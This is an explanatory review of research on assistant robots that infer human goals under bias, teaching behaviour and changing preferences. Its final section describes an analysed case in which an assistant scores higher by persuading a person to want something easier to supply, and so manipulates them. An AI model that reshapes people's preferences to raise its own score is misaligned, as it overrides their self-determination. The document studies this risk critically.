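In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task. They found that using the wrong model was a much bigger problem than irrationality itself. Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann planner harmed the assistant's inference far more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another changed it. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away to notice. An assistant that assumes a Boltzmann planner treats this as evidence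 that the distant reward isn't much better.

Hong and colleagues also mention a finding from the same work that a person with a known bias can reveal more about their goal than a perfect planner does. The multiplicative combination had this effect in the kitchen example, where a reach against habit was stronger evidence of the goal than the same reach by a person with no habit.

### Assuming that people teach

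An assistant can also be wrong about why people act. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call behaviour *pedagogic* when a person acts to reveal their goal to a robot, and *literal* when the person simply pursues the goal. They asked which is safer for a robot to assume.

In their example, a robot has to infer whether people may walk on the grass. Paving is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person walks on each equally often, while a teacher walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and then sees someone on the paving. If it assumes the person is literal, it assigns a probability of two thirds to grass being forbidden. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it concludes with certainty that grass is forbidden, which may be false if the person was only walking to the door.

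Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds for any game in which both partners want the same result:

U(teacher, R_teach) ≥ U(teacher, R_literal) ≥ U(literal, R_literal) ≥ U(literal, R_teach).

U is the pair's average score. R_literal is the robot that assumes the person is literal, and R_teach is the robot that assumes the person is a teacher. Each robot plays its best response to the person it assumes, which gives the outer two inequalities. The middle one holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well as literal behaviour with R_literal. So if the robot has to be wrong about the person, it is safer to assume that they are literal.

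They then tested the robots on earlier recordings of 60 people crossing a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points, giving eight possible rewards. Some participants only tried to score points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with those who weren't than the literal robot did with those who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly.

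One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the participants who had been asked to teach. A mixture that drew each action from the teaching model half the time and from the literal model otherwise predicted their behaviour much better than either model alone. In simulations that included this variation between people, the teaching robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Inconsistent teaching is only part of the explanation, because a teaching robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one.

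Giving the robot the mixture as its human model didn't improve its inferences either. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how better predictions can lead to worse inferences. In a kitchen version of their example, covering nine mornings, a tea drinker reaches left on two and opens the middle cupboard on one, while a coffee drinker opens the middle cupboard on two and reaches right on four. Both models described below give the tea drinker a two-thirds chance of reaching left and a one-third chance of opening the middle cupboard.

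| | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a coffee drinker opens the middle cupboard | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability that a coffee drinker reaches right | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Relative probability of all nine actions | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of coffee after the cupboard opens, with even odds at the start | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability given to the correct drink on all nine mornings | 0.125 | 0.148 |

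The paper prints a lower figure for the inaccurate model, but its probabilities give 0.148. The inaccurate model does better because its error offsets an error in the prior. The robot started with even odds, although coffee was the right answer on six of the nine mornings. If it had started with a probability of two thirds for coffee, the accurate model would have scored 0.148 and the inaccurate one 0.128. Low cross-entropy is therefore a safer guide to good inference when the prior is also right.

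Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend robots that look for signals. In their block-building task, the person could correct a robot that expected signals from any starting belief, but could not always correct one that assumed the person was planning alone. They argue that this control is valuable even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate. But their argument is about what a person could do, unlike Milli and Dragan's data on what people did. Someone who doesn't know the robot is looking for signals may send the wrong one by accident.

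### Inferring the limits along with the goal

If a wrong model of someone's limitations leads to the wrong goal, an assistant can try to infer both:

P(θ, b | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(b) × Π π(a | s, θ, b),

where b describes how the person falls short of perfect planning. It might be a habit, a mistaken belief or a limit on how far ahead they look.

In the swapped-shelf example, tea is on the left on the first morning and on the right on the second. The robot considers four equally likely types of person. Each type wants either tea or coffee on both mornings, and is either half habitual or a planner who is correct 85% of the time.

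| What the person does | Probability of tea | Probability of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches left on the first morning | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Reaches left again after the swap | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reaches right after the swap | 0.93 | 0.42 |

If the person reaches left twice, the robot gets considerable evidence of habit but none about which drink they prefer. If their reach follows the tea, that is strong evidence that they prefer tea. Had the robot ruled out habit in advance, it would have given tea a probability of 0.85 after the first morning instead of 0.74, so considering more kinds of people makes it more cautious.

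Owain Evans and colleagues applied this approach to two known biases. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, their method infers a person's preferences together with short-sighted planning or *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Suppose coffee is worth 6 and tea is worth 10 but takes two minutes longer, and the person divides each value by one plus the delay in minutes. Five minutes before the coffee is ready, coffee is worth 6/6 = 1 and tea 10/8 = 1.25, so they plan to have tea. Once the coffee is ready, it is worth 6 and the tea about 3.3, so they take the coffee. Hyperbolic discounting can explain both choices with one stable preference for tea, while a Boltzmann model can explain the switch only as a slip or a change of mind.

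Limits on planning affect behaviour differently. If the short-sighted person in Chan and colleagues' example ignores a distant reward, the assistant can't tell whether the person dislikes it or hasn't noticed it. Moving the reward closer would distinguish the two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that Hula and colleagues infer an opponent's planning depth and impulsivity in simple economic games.

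Mistaken beliefs require different evidence, which a robot could get by watching what a person does when it already knows their goal. If the person has just asked for tea and then reaches left after the swap, they probably think the tea is still on the left. The robot can take that belief into account later, when they haven't said what they want. According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues (2018) found that learning a person's own idea of how the world works made the inferred reward more accurate. Forgetting makes this harder because the person's belief may be right on Monday and out of date again on Tuesday.

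All of these methods require a designer to choose which limitations to consider. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases in general from people's behaviour on similar tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument explains why. If the possible limitations include always doing the opposite of what one wants, a person's actions are no longer evidence for one goal over another.

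### Preferences that move

In the cases so far, the person already had a preference for the assistant to discover. A cook who switches recipes breaks the assumption of a fixed goal, but a robot can sometimes detect the switch. It is harder to know what counts as help when the assistant itself changes the person's preference.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves fundamental limits on learning to help optimally when preferences can react to earlier rounds instead of being settled in advance. The paper's guarantee compares the person and robot with the best joint policy for the same sequence of preferences. Suppose the robot makes coffee by mistake on Monday and the person acquires a taste for it. If it had made tea as the person wanted, they would still want tea on Tuesday, so it is no longer fair to use the same sequence of preferences for the comparison.

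The algorithms also assume that the assistant sees the reward after each round. A kitchen robot would need a reliable sign of whether the person liked the drink, and a polite guest may not give one.

A person's behaviour can change even when their preference doesn't. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's model, the human policy is π(a | s, b, θ), where b is now the robot's belief about the goal. A person who wants tea may point at the kettle if the robot seems to expect coffee, but just fetch a cup if it already expects tea. A robot that leaves its own belief out of the model could mistake the difference in behaviour for noise or a change of mind.

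An assistant that can influence preferences may also have a reason to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can either leave a person alone or make them pursue a new reward. Suppose a robot expects a score of 0.70 if it leaves someone to enjoy their tea. It could instead persuade them to want hot water, which is easy to supply. Hot water scores 0.68 by their original preference and 1 by the new one. If the robot thinks there is a 10% probability that the new preference is the one that counts, its expected score from persuasion is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.68, or about 0.71, so it tries to persuade them.

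The robot has a reason to interfere even if it is certain about the original preference, because changing a person's behaviour raises the score whenever that behaviour falls short of the best policy for their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't account for mental integrity or self-determination. A robot that classes someone's morning tea as a habit and concludes that they would enjoy coffee slightly more would count breaking the habit as help, even if the person values the routine itself.
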